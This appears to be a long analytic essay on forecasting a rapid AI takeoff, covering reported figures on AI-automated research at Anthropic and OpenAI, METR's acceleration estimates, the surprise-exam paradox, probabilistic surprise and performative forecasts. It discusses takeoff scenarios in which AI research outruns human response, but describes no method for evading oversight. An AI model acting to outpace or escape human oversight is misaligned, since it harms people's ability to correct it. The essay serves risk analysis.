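The companies also publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.

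Such shares don't directly measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the old workload instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the staff would work only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, AI would also have to make the other 74% of the work about seven times as fast. That is possible, because AI helps with tasks it can't complete alone, but the 26% figure doesn't show it. The share could also rise because AI does extra work that people wouldn't have bothered to do before, which would add less to research than its share of the work.

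OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. An agent workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, stresses that the figure measures running time, not how many discoveries or better models resulted. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment counts as much as one that finds a better training method.

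Spending on agents has a similar weakness as a measure, though it shows how much OpenAI thinks the agents are worth. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, according to Fortune (2026). By November, the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, provides more useful figures and tracks experiments and model capabilities as well as time and money. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training). Two months earlier, OpenAI had said that its systems routinely completed tasks that would take its staff days. Both statements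 can be true, since a long task with a clear goal may be easier for an agent than a short one that requires careful engineering.

These uneven results matter for a takeoff because the work that still needs people limits how fast the rest can go. OpenAI says humans remain central to AI development.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that METR found much the same at Anthropic. AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life" that it might soon.

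### The distance from a takeoff in weeks

In the basic growth model with r at 2, a four-week takeoff requires software progress to be about 17 times as fast as in late 2025 when AI takes over the last of the research. If Anthropic's software is now improving two to three times as fast as before, it has to speed up by another factor of six to nine. By Cotra's formula, a 17-fold speed-up on a fixed stock of chips would take a labour uplift of about 290, compared with about ten today. The comparison is rough, because the 17-fold figure is relative to an estimate for the whole industry and METR's is relative to Anthropic's own past, but it suggests that today's pace is still far too slow to begin a takeoff that lasts only weeks.

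The gap could close quickly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up makes the next one come sooner, leads to superintelligence within a year. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after reading the assessment.

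METR's data can't show whether the acceleration is compounding in this way. Its main analysis fits two straight lines to the index, one before October 2025 and one after, which describes a company that sped up once. A curve that keeps getting steeper might fit as well. dprkay suspects something close to this, with an acceleration of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 more recently, but that difference is well within the range METR got by changing its analysis. Even a clear trend would come from a period in which people chose the research directions and AI helped them, so it couldn't show how much faster the work would go without people.

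A measurement like METR's would also be too slow to catch a takeoff that lasted only weeks. The index gets a new point only when Anthropic has a new model to test, and METR needed many months of models to be fairly confident that the slope had changed. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own warning threshold for doubled progress by 15 July, almost four months before the public learned of it. The assessment took eleven weeks, more than twice the length of a four-week takeoff.

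## The argument that a foreseen surprise is no surprise

If measurements come too late to catch a takeoff that lasts only weeks, a useful warning would have to come from a forecast. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Vatsa (2026) argues that such a forecast is logically impossible, because predicting a surprise singularity is a contradiction and "if you predicted it accurately, you're not surprised". A later version of the essay on Vatsa's website, veda.ng, applies the argument to a hard takeoff "over days or weeks".

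Vatsa makes the argument in a few lines. At its strongest, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A hard takeoff is, by definition, a surprise.
2. If someone makes a credible forecast of an event, the event is no longer a surprise.
3. So no credible forecast of a hard takeoff can come true, because an event that people had foreseen wouldn't count as a hard takeoff.

The first premise has some support. Vinge defined a hard takeoff partly by its lack of obvious precursors, and Bostrom imagined one that nobody notices until it is too late. The second premise sounds like a truism. If the argument works, better estimates of the returns to research or of labour uplift could never help anyone forecast a hard takeoff, because the meaning of the words would rule out a forecast.

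Vatsa also argues that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, just as a dog can't understand quantum mechanics. That may be true of a superintelligence's plans, but it doesn't rule out predicting that one will arrive. A beginner can confidently predict losing to a chess grandmaster without foreseeing the grandmaster's moves.

### The surprise examination

Philosophers have argued about a very similar puzzle since the 1940s. Sorensen's *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox* (1982) traces its first appearance in print to a 1948 article by D. J. O'Connor, in which a military commander announces a surprise blackout exercise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, also by Sorensen, finds the reasoning behind the puzzle in German folktales dating back to 1756.

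In the version about a school, a teacher announces on Sunday that there will be an exam at noon on one day from Monday to Friday. She adds that it will be a surprise, meaning that on the evening before the exam the students won't know it is coming. The students then argue that she can't do this:

- If Thursday evening comes and there has been no exam, only Friday is left. The students would know the exam was the next day, so it can't be on Friday.
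- If Wednesday evening comes and there has been no exam, only Thursday and Friday are left. They have already ruled out Friday, so they would know the exam was on Thursday. It can't be on Thursday either.
- On Tuesday evening, with Thursday and Friday ruled out, they would know the exam was on Wednesday, so it can't be on Wednesday.
- The same reasoning rules out Tuesday and then Monday.

The students conclude that there can be no surprise exam and stop worrying about it. On Wednesday at noon the teacher gives the exam, and none of them expected it, so everything she announced on Sunday has come true.

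Vatsa and the students both respond to an announced surprise by arguing that the announcement makes it impossible. Vatsa's version is shorter because it doesn't involve a series of possible dates. The exam does take place and surprise the class, so the students must have made a mistake, and Vatsa may have made the same one.

### Where the students go wrong

O'Connor thought there was no mistake. He compared the commander's announcement to sentences such as "I am not speaking now", which can't be true when somebody says it aloud, though it isn't a contradiction. On this view, a teacher who wants to give a surprise exam should keep quiet about it, and a takeoff could surprise people only if forecasters kept quiet too. O'Connor soon changed his mind and accepted Peter Alexander's suggestion that the commander had promised the exercise only if its conditions could be met.

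One objection to O'Connor's first view is that the announcement gives away only part of the surprise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the students know that there will be an exam, but they may still not know the day. They also know that they don't know it, which gives them a reason to revise. A student who missed Sunday's announcement is just as ignorant of the day but has no such reason.

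In 1951 the philosopher Michael Scriven noticed that the event can still happen and surprise everyone, which O'Connor had missed. He wrote that "this flavour of logic refuted by the world makes the paradox rather fascinating". In Martin Gardner's version, from a book chapter excerpted on the Cambridge Blog, a lawyer proves to a condemned man that the judge can't hang him without breaking his word. The hangman arrives on Thursday morning, to the prisoner's great surprise.

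Scriven argued that the announcement can be either a statement about what will happen or an "ordainment", a guarantee that the listeners are entitled to reason from. As a guarantee, it undermines itself, so the students can't properly conclude anything from it. An exam on any day will therefore surprise them, which makes the statement true. This distinction weakens the comparison with AI, because a teacher can guarantee an exam, while someone who forecasts a takeoff is only making a statement.

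The logician W. V. Quine, in 1953, cut the week down to a single day. A judge tells a prisoner that the hangman will come at noon tomorrow and that the prisoner won't know this in advance. It looks as though the judge has contradicted himself. Quine thought the prisoner should consider four possibilities:

- The hangman will come, and the prisoner knows it now.
- The hangman won't come, and the prisoner knows it now.
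- The hangman won't come, and the prisoner doesn't know it now.
- The hangman will come, and the prisoner doesn't know it now.

The prisoner doesn't know what will happen, so only the last two cases are open, and in the last one the judge's decree comes true. The prisoner's mistake was to treat the decree as something he knew. Once he admits that the judge could be wrong, he can't rule out even the last day, so he has no basis for ruling out the earlier ones.

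Ardon Lyon objected that by Quine's standard nobody could know anything about the future. It is also odd to deny that the students learn anything from the teacher, since they usually do when she tells them which topics she will teach or how she will grade their work. The second objection is reasonable for schools but has much less force for AI, because nobody who forecasts a takeoff controls when it happens.

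In 1960, David Kaplan and Richard Montague thought Quine had missed an important point, that the announcement refers to itself. Chow (1998), in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, explains why the students' argument needs this self-reference. Suppose "surprise" means only that the students can't deduce the day from the fact that there will be an exam this week. They can then rule out Friday but not Thursday, because ruling out Thursday requires using the promise of surprise itself as a premise. So they must take the teacher to mean something like "there will be an exam, and you can't deduce its date from this announcement".

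Chow goes through a proof that a statement of this kind contradicts itself. Presumably the teacher meant something weaker. The exam on Wednesday does surprise the students in the ordinary psychological sense, and the elimination doesn't work with that meaning of surprise.

Kaplan and Montague also removed days from a modified version of the decree until none were left. The decree then reads "K knows on Sunday afternoon that the present decree is false", where K is the prisoner. If the decree is true, K knows that it is false, so it must be false, because people can know only what is true. This contradiction proves that the decree is false. But K can follow the proof, so K knows that the decree is false, which makes it true.

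Several philosophers have replied that this is a relative of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") and has little to do with surprises. Whether or not they are right, an ordinary forecast doesn't have the same problem. Somebody might predict that AI will go from human level to far beyond it within three weeks in 2029, and that most governments won't expect it. That prediction is partly about what governments will believe, but not about what anyone can deduce from the prediction itself.

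Sorensen's own solution uses a type of sentence that the philosopher G. E. Moore found puzzling. "It is raining, but John doesn't know it" can be true, and John's sister can know that it is true, but John can't, because if he knew it was raining, the second half would be false. Sorensen calls a truth like this a blindspot for John.

If there has been no exam by Thursday evening, the teacher's announcement amounts to "the exam is tomorrow, and you don't know it". This is a blindspot for the students. They may have been right to trust the announcement on Sunday, but they can no longer know it is true, even though they have forgotten nothing and the teacher has given them no new reason to distrust her. So even a Friday exam would surprise them. The teacher's colleagues, whom she isn't trying to surprise, can work out on Thursday evening that the exam must be the next day.

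This seems to be the best diagnosis, because it explains why the elimination fails at the first step, as Quine thought, while still allowing that the students learned something on Sunday.

In 1968 Robert Binkley used Moore's sentences to reach a stronger conclusion, that the students shouldn't believe the announcement on Sunday because they can foresee that they would stop believing it by Thursday evening. But they would stop believing it only if four days passed without an exam, and on Sunday they have no reason to expect that. The same reply applies to someone who predicts a hard takeoff before 2035. She would give up the prediction if 2035 came without one, but that is no reason to give it up now.

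Philosophers still disagree about the puzzle. Chow found nearly a hundred papers on it by 1998 and no consensus. More recently, Immerman, in *Question closure to solve the surprise test*, rejected the principle that people know whatever they competently deduce from what they know. Chow thinks much of the disagreement is unnecessary, because the puzzle can be made precise in several ways, and different solutions can be right about different versions. In any case, the elimination argument does not apply to a takeoff, because a takeoff has no last possible day and is not certain to happen.

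### No last day and no certainty

The students begin with Friday because the exam can't be any later, but nobody has such a date for a takeoff, so the same reasoning can't start. On 31 December 2000, the last day on which Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine could have come true, the sensible conclusion was that Good had been wrong about the date, not that the machine had to appear before midnight.

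Announcing a surprise isn't puzzling when there is no last day on which it could happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a professor who rolls a die at the start of every class and gives a quiz whenever it lands on six. The students know how she chooses, and they can be almost sure that there will be a quiz at some point in the term. But they can't know on any evening that there will be one the next day, so the quizzes will surprise them even though she has announced them.

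The argument depends just as much on the students being certain that there will be an exam. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the teacher will forget it, and that otherwise all five days are equally likely. If there has been no exam by Thursday evening, they should put the chance of a Friday exam at 64%, since the teacher may have forgotten. They then don't know that the exam is coming, so they can't rule out a surprise exam on Friday, and without ruling out Friday they can't rule out Thursday.

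Researchers are far less certain of a takeoff than the students are of their exam. Forethought urges people to start preparing for an intelligence explosion now, but says only that there is a "serious chance" of one. A takeoff in days or weeks is less likely still. If several years pass without one, an observer could conclude that it is getting closer or that it isn't coming. Either way, the observer isn't in the position of the students on Thursday evening, who can deduce that the exam must be on Friday.

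Forecasters can sometimes rule out the earliest dates for a takeoff. In the basic growth model, a four-week takeoff can't begin until AI research is at least ten times as fast as it was in 2025. If that model is right and research is only twice as fast, such a takeoff won't begin next week. This creates no paradox, because ruling out next week doesn't rule out the week after. Research might speed up in the meantime.

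### What the surprise is about

The second premise, that a credible forecast removes the surprise, also conflates two kinds of foresight. A person can foresee that an event will come without foreseeing when or what it will be like, so a forecast removes surprise only about what it covers.

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first saw that nuclear chain reactions were possible. When he wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. His warning was correct and worth sending even without a date. An official who believed it might still have been astonished by a successful test in July 1945, or equally astonished by one in 1942.

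A person can even foresee a surprise without knowing what it will be about. Authors do this when they write in a preface that their book must contain mistakes. An author believes each statement in her book, or she would have taken it out, but she expects to have made some errors because other careful authors have. *Epistemic Paradoxes* mentions a mathematics textbook whose author apologised in 1952 for its errors, though he could not have said which statements were wrong. The 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections.

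*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post, suggests that people may fail to foresee something crucial about a takeoff that a little more effort would have revealed. Its author felt this way after missing crucial developments in both the Covid pandemic and AI progress. Predicting such a surprise is not contradictory, but it isn't much use for planning because it doesn't tell anyone which feature to look for. A forecast of a takeoff's likely speed, or of the company where it might start, is more useful and can still leave the date open.

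Someone could correctly forecast a hard takeoff and still be surprised by which week it starts. The argument works only if the forecast removes every kind of surprise, and few forecasts are that complete.

### Who is surprised

Neither premise specifies who is surprised. Chow describes a version of the exam puzzle, invented by Sorensen, that makes this easy to see because everything in it happens at one moment. A teacher lines up five students, with Art at the front, followed by Bob, Carl, Don and Eric, so that each can see only the backs of the students in front. She puts a gold star on one student's back and silver stars on the other four. She announces that the student with the gold star must take an exam and won't know it until the line breaks up.

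The students object that it can't be Eric, because he would see four silver stars and know that the gold one was his. Don can then rule himself out if he sees three silver stars, and so on to the front of the line. Now suppose the gold star is on Carl's back. Carl can't see it, so he will be surprised. Don and Eric can see it, so they know who will take the exam and can predict with complete confidence that Carl will be surprised. Their prediction isn't contradictory, because it is about somebody else's surprise.

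An engineer at an AI company would be in Don's position if she saw from internal results that a takeoff was likely within a month and expected it to surprise government ministers. Toner and colleagues' warning of strategic surprise is a forecast of this sort. Ministers who hear such a forecast could make it false by acting on it, but that depends on what they do, not on logic.

If Don whispers to Carl that he has the gold star, Carl will no longer be surprised, provided he believes Don. The second premise covers this condition only with the word "credible", which can mean either that a forecast deserves to be believed or that people do believe it. A forecaster's job is to produce a forecast that deserves belief, but only one that people believe removes their surprise. People often don't believe a well-supported forecast, because they may never hear it, or may hear it along with ten bad ones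 and trust none of them.

*What Makes Something Surprising?*, a philosophical paper, draws a related distinction between descriptive and normative notions of surprise. Roughly, the descriptive notion is about what does surprise people, and the normative notion is about what is surprising given their situation. If a government ignored good evidence that a takeoff was near, the takeoff might surprise ministers in the descriptive sense without being surprising in the normative sense. A claim that a hard takeoff would surprise the world is usually about the descriptive sense, so it can be true even if somebody published an excellent forecast.

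### What is left of the argument

A small part of the argument is correct. One person can't confidently expect a takeoff to begin on a given Friday and also be surprised when it does. "A takeoff will begin on Friday, and I don't expect it to" is an example of Moore's paradox. The sentence could be true, and a colleague could know it, but the speaker can't reasonably believe it.

This limit applies only when the forecast is specific. *Epistemic Paradoxes* points out that a person can reasonably believe that either the number of stars is even and she doesn't believe it is, or it is odd and she doesn't believe it is. She can't believe either half on its own. In the same way, a forecaster can say that a takeoff will begin in some week of the next ten years and that, whichever week it is, she won't be expecting it then. She would contradict herself only if she also named the week.

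If something surprises everybody in every respect, nobody forecast it. The version on veda.ng, in which a transition that is "a genuine surprise" was by definition not predicted, is close to this claim. But this follows from the meaning of "surprise", so it is equally true of a bank failure or an election result that nobody predicted, and people forecast bank failures and elections all the time. It also leaves open whether somebody could have predicted the event with better evidence.

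### A foreseen takeoff would be just as fast

The first premise, that a hard takeoff is by definition a surprise, is the weakest part of the argument. Speed defines a hard takeoff, and veda.ng also starts with speed and adds surprise in the next step. In the original essay, Vatsa even allows that if the singularity is fast, "we might see it coming". Vinge did include a lack of obvious precursors in his definition, but whether a fast takeoff would have precursors is a factual question that people can investigate.

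Suppose an AI company announces on 1 March that its research will be fully automated on 1 April and that it expects to have vastly superhuman systems by the end of April. Everyone believes the announcement, and it proves correct to the day. Nobody is surprised, but the takeoff still lasts only four weeks. Someone could decline to call it a hard takeoff because it was foreseen, but they would then need another name for an event that is just as fast as a surprise takeoff and leaves people just as little time once it has begun.

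With a month's notice, the company could delay the start, and a government could intervene if it already had the legal power. But a month would be far too short to build up an inspectorate or negotiate a treaty. Yudkowsky thought that even years of notice might not be enough. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* paraphrases him as saying that self-driving cars might become practical a few years before AI destroys the world, but that lobbying the government to allow them would take longer.

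If a response takes years to build, a forecast without a date could be more useful than an exact date given a month ahead. The students who took the teacher seriously on Sunday could start revising that evening without knowing the day, and Forethought wants governments and companies to start preparing in the same way. The later version of Vatsa's essay similarly recommends building something that will still work if its builders have guessed the speed of takeoff wrong.

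## Forecasting with probabilities, and forecasts that change events

Someone who correctly forecasts a hard takeoff can still be surprised by the week it begins, and probabilities can measure that surprise. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a hard takeoff in the next year at 20% and has no reason to think any one week more likely than another.

### How much surprise a forecast leaves

The forecast implies a hazard rate, which is the probability that an event happens in the next period, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate is h every week, the chance of getting through 52 weeks without a takeoff is (1 − h)^52. The forecaster puts that chance at 80%, so

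(1 − h)^52 = 0.8, which gives h ≈ 0.0043, or 0.43% a week

Information theory offers a way to measure how surprising an event of probability p is:

surprise in bits = log₂(1/p)

A fair coin landing heads gives one bit of surprise, and each halving of an event's probability adds another bit. If a forecaster gave a 0.43% chance to a takeoff in a week and it happened, the surprise would be 7.9 bits, about as much as eight heads in a row. That wouldn't mean she had made a mistake. If she is well calibrated and gives a 0.43% chance to each of many unrelated events, about one in 230 will happen, and each of those will surprise her by the same amount.

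| Chance of a takeoff within the year | Hazard rate per week | Surprise in the week it begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.019% | 12.3 bits |
| 20% | 0.43% | 7.9 bits |
| 50% | 1.3% | 6.2 bits |
| 90% | 4.3% | 4.5 bits |

A minister who had put the chance at 1% would have thought a takeoff that week about 22 times less likely than the forecaster did, so he would be over four bits more surprised. Even someone who was 90% sure of a takeoff within the year would be surprised that it happened that week.

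Better evidence about timing would reduce the surprise further. If the forecaster learned that no takeoff could begin before October, but still gave a 20% chance for the year, the hazard rate in the last thirteen weeks would be 1.7% a week and the surprise 5.9 bits. The surprise also depends on the length of the period used. Under the original forecast it is 10.7 bits when counted by the day, so comparing people's surprise only makes sense if the periods are the same length. Bits also don't measure how prepared anyone is, since a government with a good plan and one with no plan could be equally surprised by the week in which takeoff began.

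### Surprise before a deadline

In the 20% forecast, a takeoff would be equally surprising in any week because there may be no takeoff at all. If the forecaster were certain that one would begin within the year, it would become less surprising with each week that passed without one. With 52 equally likely weeks, a takeoff in the first week would carry 5.7 bits of surprise. If none had begun by the last week, she would know it was about to start, and it would carry zero bits.

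A teacher planning a surprise exam faces this problem, and can choose the probability of holding the exam on each day to make the average surprise as high as possible. In *Maximizing Surprise*, Borwein (2005) presents the solution he published in 2000 with David Borwein and Pierre Maréchal. They calculate the surprise on each day from the chance of an exam that day, given that there has been none so far.

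The solution works backwards from Friday. Eshragh (2020), in *Surprise Maximization*, gives a simpler derivation in which the teacher has a fixed sum of probability to spend over the week, like money. An exam on Friday surprises nobody, but the possibility of one keeps a Thursday exam surprising. On Thursday the teacher should therefore spend only 1/e of whatever is left, or about 37%, and save the rest for Friday. In general, if h is the hazard rate on one day, the best hazard rate for the day before is h·e^(−h). For a five-day week, the results are:

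| Day | Chance of an exam that day | Chance if there has been none so far | Surprise if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16.2% | 16.2% | 2.6 bits |
| Tuesday | 16.5% | 19.7% | 2.3 bits |
| Wednesday | 17.1% | 25.5% | 2.0 bits |
| Thursday | 18.4% | 36.8% | 1.4 bits |
| Friday | 31.7% | 100% | 0 bits |

The average surprise is 1.42 bits, only slightly more than the 1.38 bits from giving every day the same 20% chance. As the number of days grows, the chance that maximizes surprise for the last day levels off at about 2.1 times the chance for the first. If the event can happen at any moment, not just once a day, Borwein shows that a completely even spread is best.

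Nobody chooses the date of a takeoff to surprise people, as the teacher does in the surprise exam paradox. But a forecaster who knows only the deadline, and so treats all dates before it as equally likely, is already about as open to surprise as a deadline allows. She is even more open to surprise without a deadline. The 80% chance that no takeoff happens this year keeps a takeoff surprising in every week, including the last, because even then she can't conclude that it must happen.

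### What a forecaster should expect to believe later

The forecaster will change her estimate as evidence comes in. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If that average were higher than her estimate today, she would already have a reason to raise her estimate.

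Carlsmith shows that people can still predict which way their own beliefs will move. Suppose someone about to read an election result in the newspaper is 99% sure that Trump has won. His confidence has a 99% chance of rising to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero. He can be nearly sure that it will rise, but its expected value is still 99%.

Carlsmith once broke the rule himself. He had estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI did arrive. He expected to be much more frightened than that if he faced machines that surpassed people in science and strategy, so he decided that 5% was too low. This reasoning works only if the later belief is likely to be more accurate. As he points out, someone with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem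 more likely once he is on the plane, but that is no reason to think it more likely now.

The rule also limits how often a forecaster can expect to become alarmed. She should give at most a one-in-x chance to her probability growing x-fold. Suppose she puts the chance of a hard takeoff in the next ten years at 2%, and governments will act only when her estimate reaches 50%. That would be a 25-fold rise, so she should give it at most a 4% chance. Even if her estimate reached exactly 50% before every real takeoff, half the alarms would be false. A government that wants fewer false alarms must wait for stronger evidence, which may come too late or not at all.

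People can grow more worried about a risk without having made a mistake earlier. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the people on board, so they start with an 8% chance of dying. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign a mile ahead. They should expect to see no sign, which would raise their estimate to 10%, though they would still think they will probably survive.

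Much the same applies to someone who thinks AI research will probably be fully automated but that a takeoff in weeks is unlikely. She should expect to become more worried as automation approaches, and to relax only if it arrives and progress stays slow. But her estimate should rise only slightly, such as from 8% to 10%. If it jumped to 50% when automation arrived as she had predicted, her earlier figure was probably too low.

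### A warning sign and when it arrives

Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance that a takeoff will begin in the next month. She watches for a warning sign, such as a sudden jump in how much research a company's AI systems do without help. She thinks the sign would appear before 80% of takeoffs, but also in 10% of months not followed by a takeoff.

Out of 1,000 such months, a takeoff would follow 20, and the sign would appear in 16 of those 20. It would also appear in 98 of the other 980. A takeoff would therefore follow 16 of the 114 months with the sign, or 14%, and four of the 886 months without it, or 0.45%.

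The two results average back to the starting figure, as Carlsmith's rule requires:

11.4% × 14% + 88.6% × 0.45% ≈ 2%

Seeing the sign raises the probability of a takeoff sevenfold, but six out of seven alarms would still be false. The warning system would also make the takeoffs it missed more surprising. A takeoff in a given month would carry 5.6 bits of surprise without the system, and 7.8 bits if the forecaster had looked for the sign and not found it.

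Seeing a second sign that was just as reliable as the first, and independent of it, would raise the chance of a takeoff to 57%. But two measures of AI progress at the same company are unlikely to be independent, since a new model could push up both without a takeoff following.

The two reliability figures would also be hard to check. Tracking a sign over years without a takeoff can show how often it gives a false alarm. But nobody has ever seen a hard takeoff, so the 80% figure would have to come from theory.

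The calculation also assumes that the forecaster sees the sign before the takeoff. Suppose the real sign appears only once a takeoff is under way, as it would if she were watching for software efficiency to double within days. Companies report every thirteen weeks, and the takeoff lasts three. If the takeoff is equally likely to start at any time, it has a 77% chance of beginning and ending between two reports. In that case, the last report before the takeoff would be no more likely to contain the sign than any other report. The 80% in the calculation then falls to 10%, the false-alarm rate, and the chance of a takeoff stays at 2% whether or not the sign appears.

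In the other 23% of cases, a report would come during the takeoff, with about a week and a half left on average. Even this assumes someone can publish the data immediately, but METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks.

Daily reports would solve part of the problem, but a sign that appears well before the takeoff would be better. Carlsmith compares the worst case to a car accident, where the driver thinks the risk is low until a split second before the crash. He doesn't think everything about AI will be like this, and says people should look hard for earlier clues. How much warning people get therefore depends on which clues exist and how soon anyone can read them, as well as on the quality of the forecast.

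### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The discussion so far has assumed that a forecast does not affect the takeoff. But if a government believes the forecast and stops the takeoff, its response may make the forecast wrong. This is a more serious problem than the objection that predicting a surprise is a contradiction.

Economists have long faced the same problem, which *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces to Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change how people behaved, and therefore the economy itself. On a small scale, a traffic service that predicts a road will be quiet can lead drivers to switch to that road and fill it up.

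In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a forecaster could allow in advance for a forecast's effect on events. They distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. They found that a correct public prediction exists as long as people's reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published number never makes the outcome jump. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts that year.

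A graph shows why. The horizontal axis is the published risk, from 0 to 100%, and the vertical axis is the actual risk once people have reacted to it. On the diagonal, the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left, because the actual risk can't be below zero, and ends on or below it at the right, because the risk can't exceed 100%. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the number at that point will be correct after publication.

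Suppose the risk of a takeoff is 40% if nobody does anything, and governments tighten their restrictions gradually as the published risk rises:

actual risk = 40% − ½ × published risk

Suppose the risk is 40% without restrictions, and a published forecast leads to restrictions that lower the risk by half the published number. If the forecaster publishes 40%, the risk falls to 20%. If she publishes 20%, it falls to 30%. The correct forecast is about 26.7%, because publishing it lowers the risk by about 13.3 percentage points, to 26.7%.

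To find this number, the forecaster needs to know how governments will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that this includes knowing how far they will believe her. If they reacted only half as strongly as she expected, a published risk of 26.7% would lead to an actual risk of 33.3%, and the right number would have been 32%. So a correct number can exist even if no one can find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, argues that when the economy is uncertain, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

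Forecasts can also make themselves come true. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same as others, such as depositors in a bank run. If AI companies speed up because they expect their rivals to, a forecast of a race could help start one. *AI 2027* mentions that people sometimes mix predictions with recommendations in the hope of such an effect. It says it is "emphatically" not doing this and expresses hope that the events it describes won't happen. A forecast can have this effect even if its writers don't intend it, but a race that follows a forecast may have other causes.

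### When no published number is right

Governments might react abruptly. For example, a treaty or law could require a pause in AI research once the published risk reaches a threshold. Suppose the risk of a takeoff is 40% without a pause and 10% with one, and governments pause only if the published risk is 30% or more.

- If the forecaster publishes 40%, governments pause and the risk is 10%.
- If she publishes 10%, they don't pause and the risk is 40%.
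- If she publishes 29%, they still don't pause and the risk is 40%.
- If she publishes 30%, they pause and the risk is 10%.

Any published number below 30% is too low, and any number from 30% up is too high, because governments' reaction at that threshold moves the actual probability from above the published number to below it. No published number can therefore be right, even if the forecaster knows exactly how governments will behave and how dangerous AI research is.

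*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) finds that forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing at random between forecasts. Here, the forecaster could publish 29.9% two thirds of the time and 30% the other third. The risk would then be 40% two thirds of the time and 10% the rest, which averages 30%, so her forecasts would be almost exactly right on average. But each forecast would be wrong by at least ten percentage points, and whether the world paused AI research would depend on her random choice.

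Perdomo doesn't recommend such forecasts either, and shows that they can match outcomes on average while being as uninformative as possible. In his example, the risk is one percentage point above the published number when that number is 50% or lower, and one point below it when the number is higher. A forecaster who sometimes publishes 50% and sometimes a number just above it is right on average, but her forecast is hardly better than a coin toss. If she had published 0% or 100%, the outcome would have matched her forecast 99% of the time. His method for finding forecasts that are right on average also relies on many rounds of publishing predictions and observing the results, but there may be only one takeoff.

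Rewarding accuracy can make things worse. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the published probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster normally gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is generally not true when the forecast influences the outcome.

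In the pause example, if the forecaster publishes a number just below 30%, her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she publishes 30%, governments pause and her expected score falls to 0.13, the best she can get. So she publishes 30% even though she believes that the risk will then be 10%. Here the scoring happens to reward the safer outcome, because a 10% risk is easier to predict than a 40% one. A takeoff that her forecast made certain would be even easier to predict.

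Computer scientists have studied such problems under the name performative prediction since 2020. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, much of this work is about machine-learning models that make predictions about many people and learn from the results. If the predictions affect people's behaviour only weakly, repeated retraining can settle on a stable model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes judging a predictive model by how strongly it can change its surroundings and how severe the changes would be. A takeoff forecast might have little influence on most days but an enormous influence on the day it crossed a legal threshold. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a problem can fit the performative prediction framework and still have a more practical solution.

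### Conditional forecasts

In the pause example, the practical solution is to publish two numbers, a 40% risk without a pause and a 10% risk with one. If governments read both and decide to pause, their decision doesn't make either number wrong. The forecaster no longer has to predict what governments will do, which her own forecast kept changing.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when a forecast that affects events can still be accurate. In their example, no single forecast of Covid-19 cases can be right if forecasting many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, and forecasting few leads people to do nothing, so cases rise. But a forecast can be right if it predicts many cases without distancing and few with it. They also cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate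 Change, which predicts temperatures separately for different air pollution scenarios.

The remedy works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision it is conditional on, which may not be true of a takeoff forecast. Suppose governments don't pause, but rival companies see the published 40% forecast, conclude that a takeoff is close, and move more of their chips to AI research. The risk without a pause might then rise to 50%, so publishing the forecast would again have changed the probability it was meant to estimate. The forecaster would have to add conditions for what the companies do, and each new condition would double the number of cases she had to estimate.

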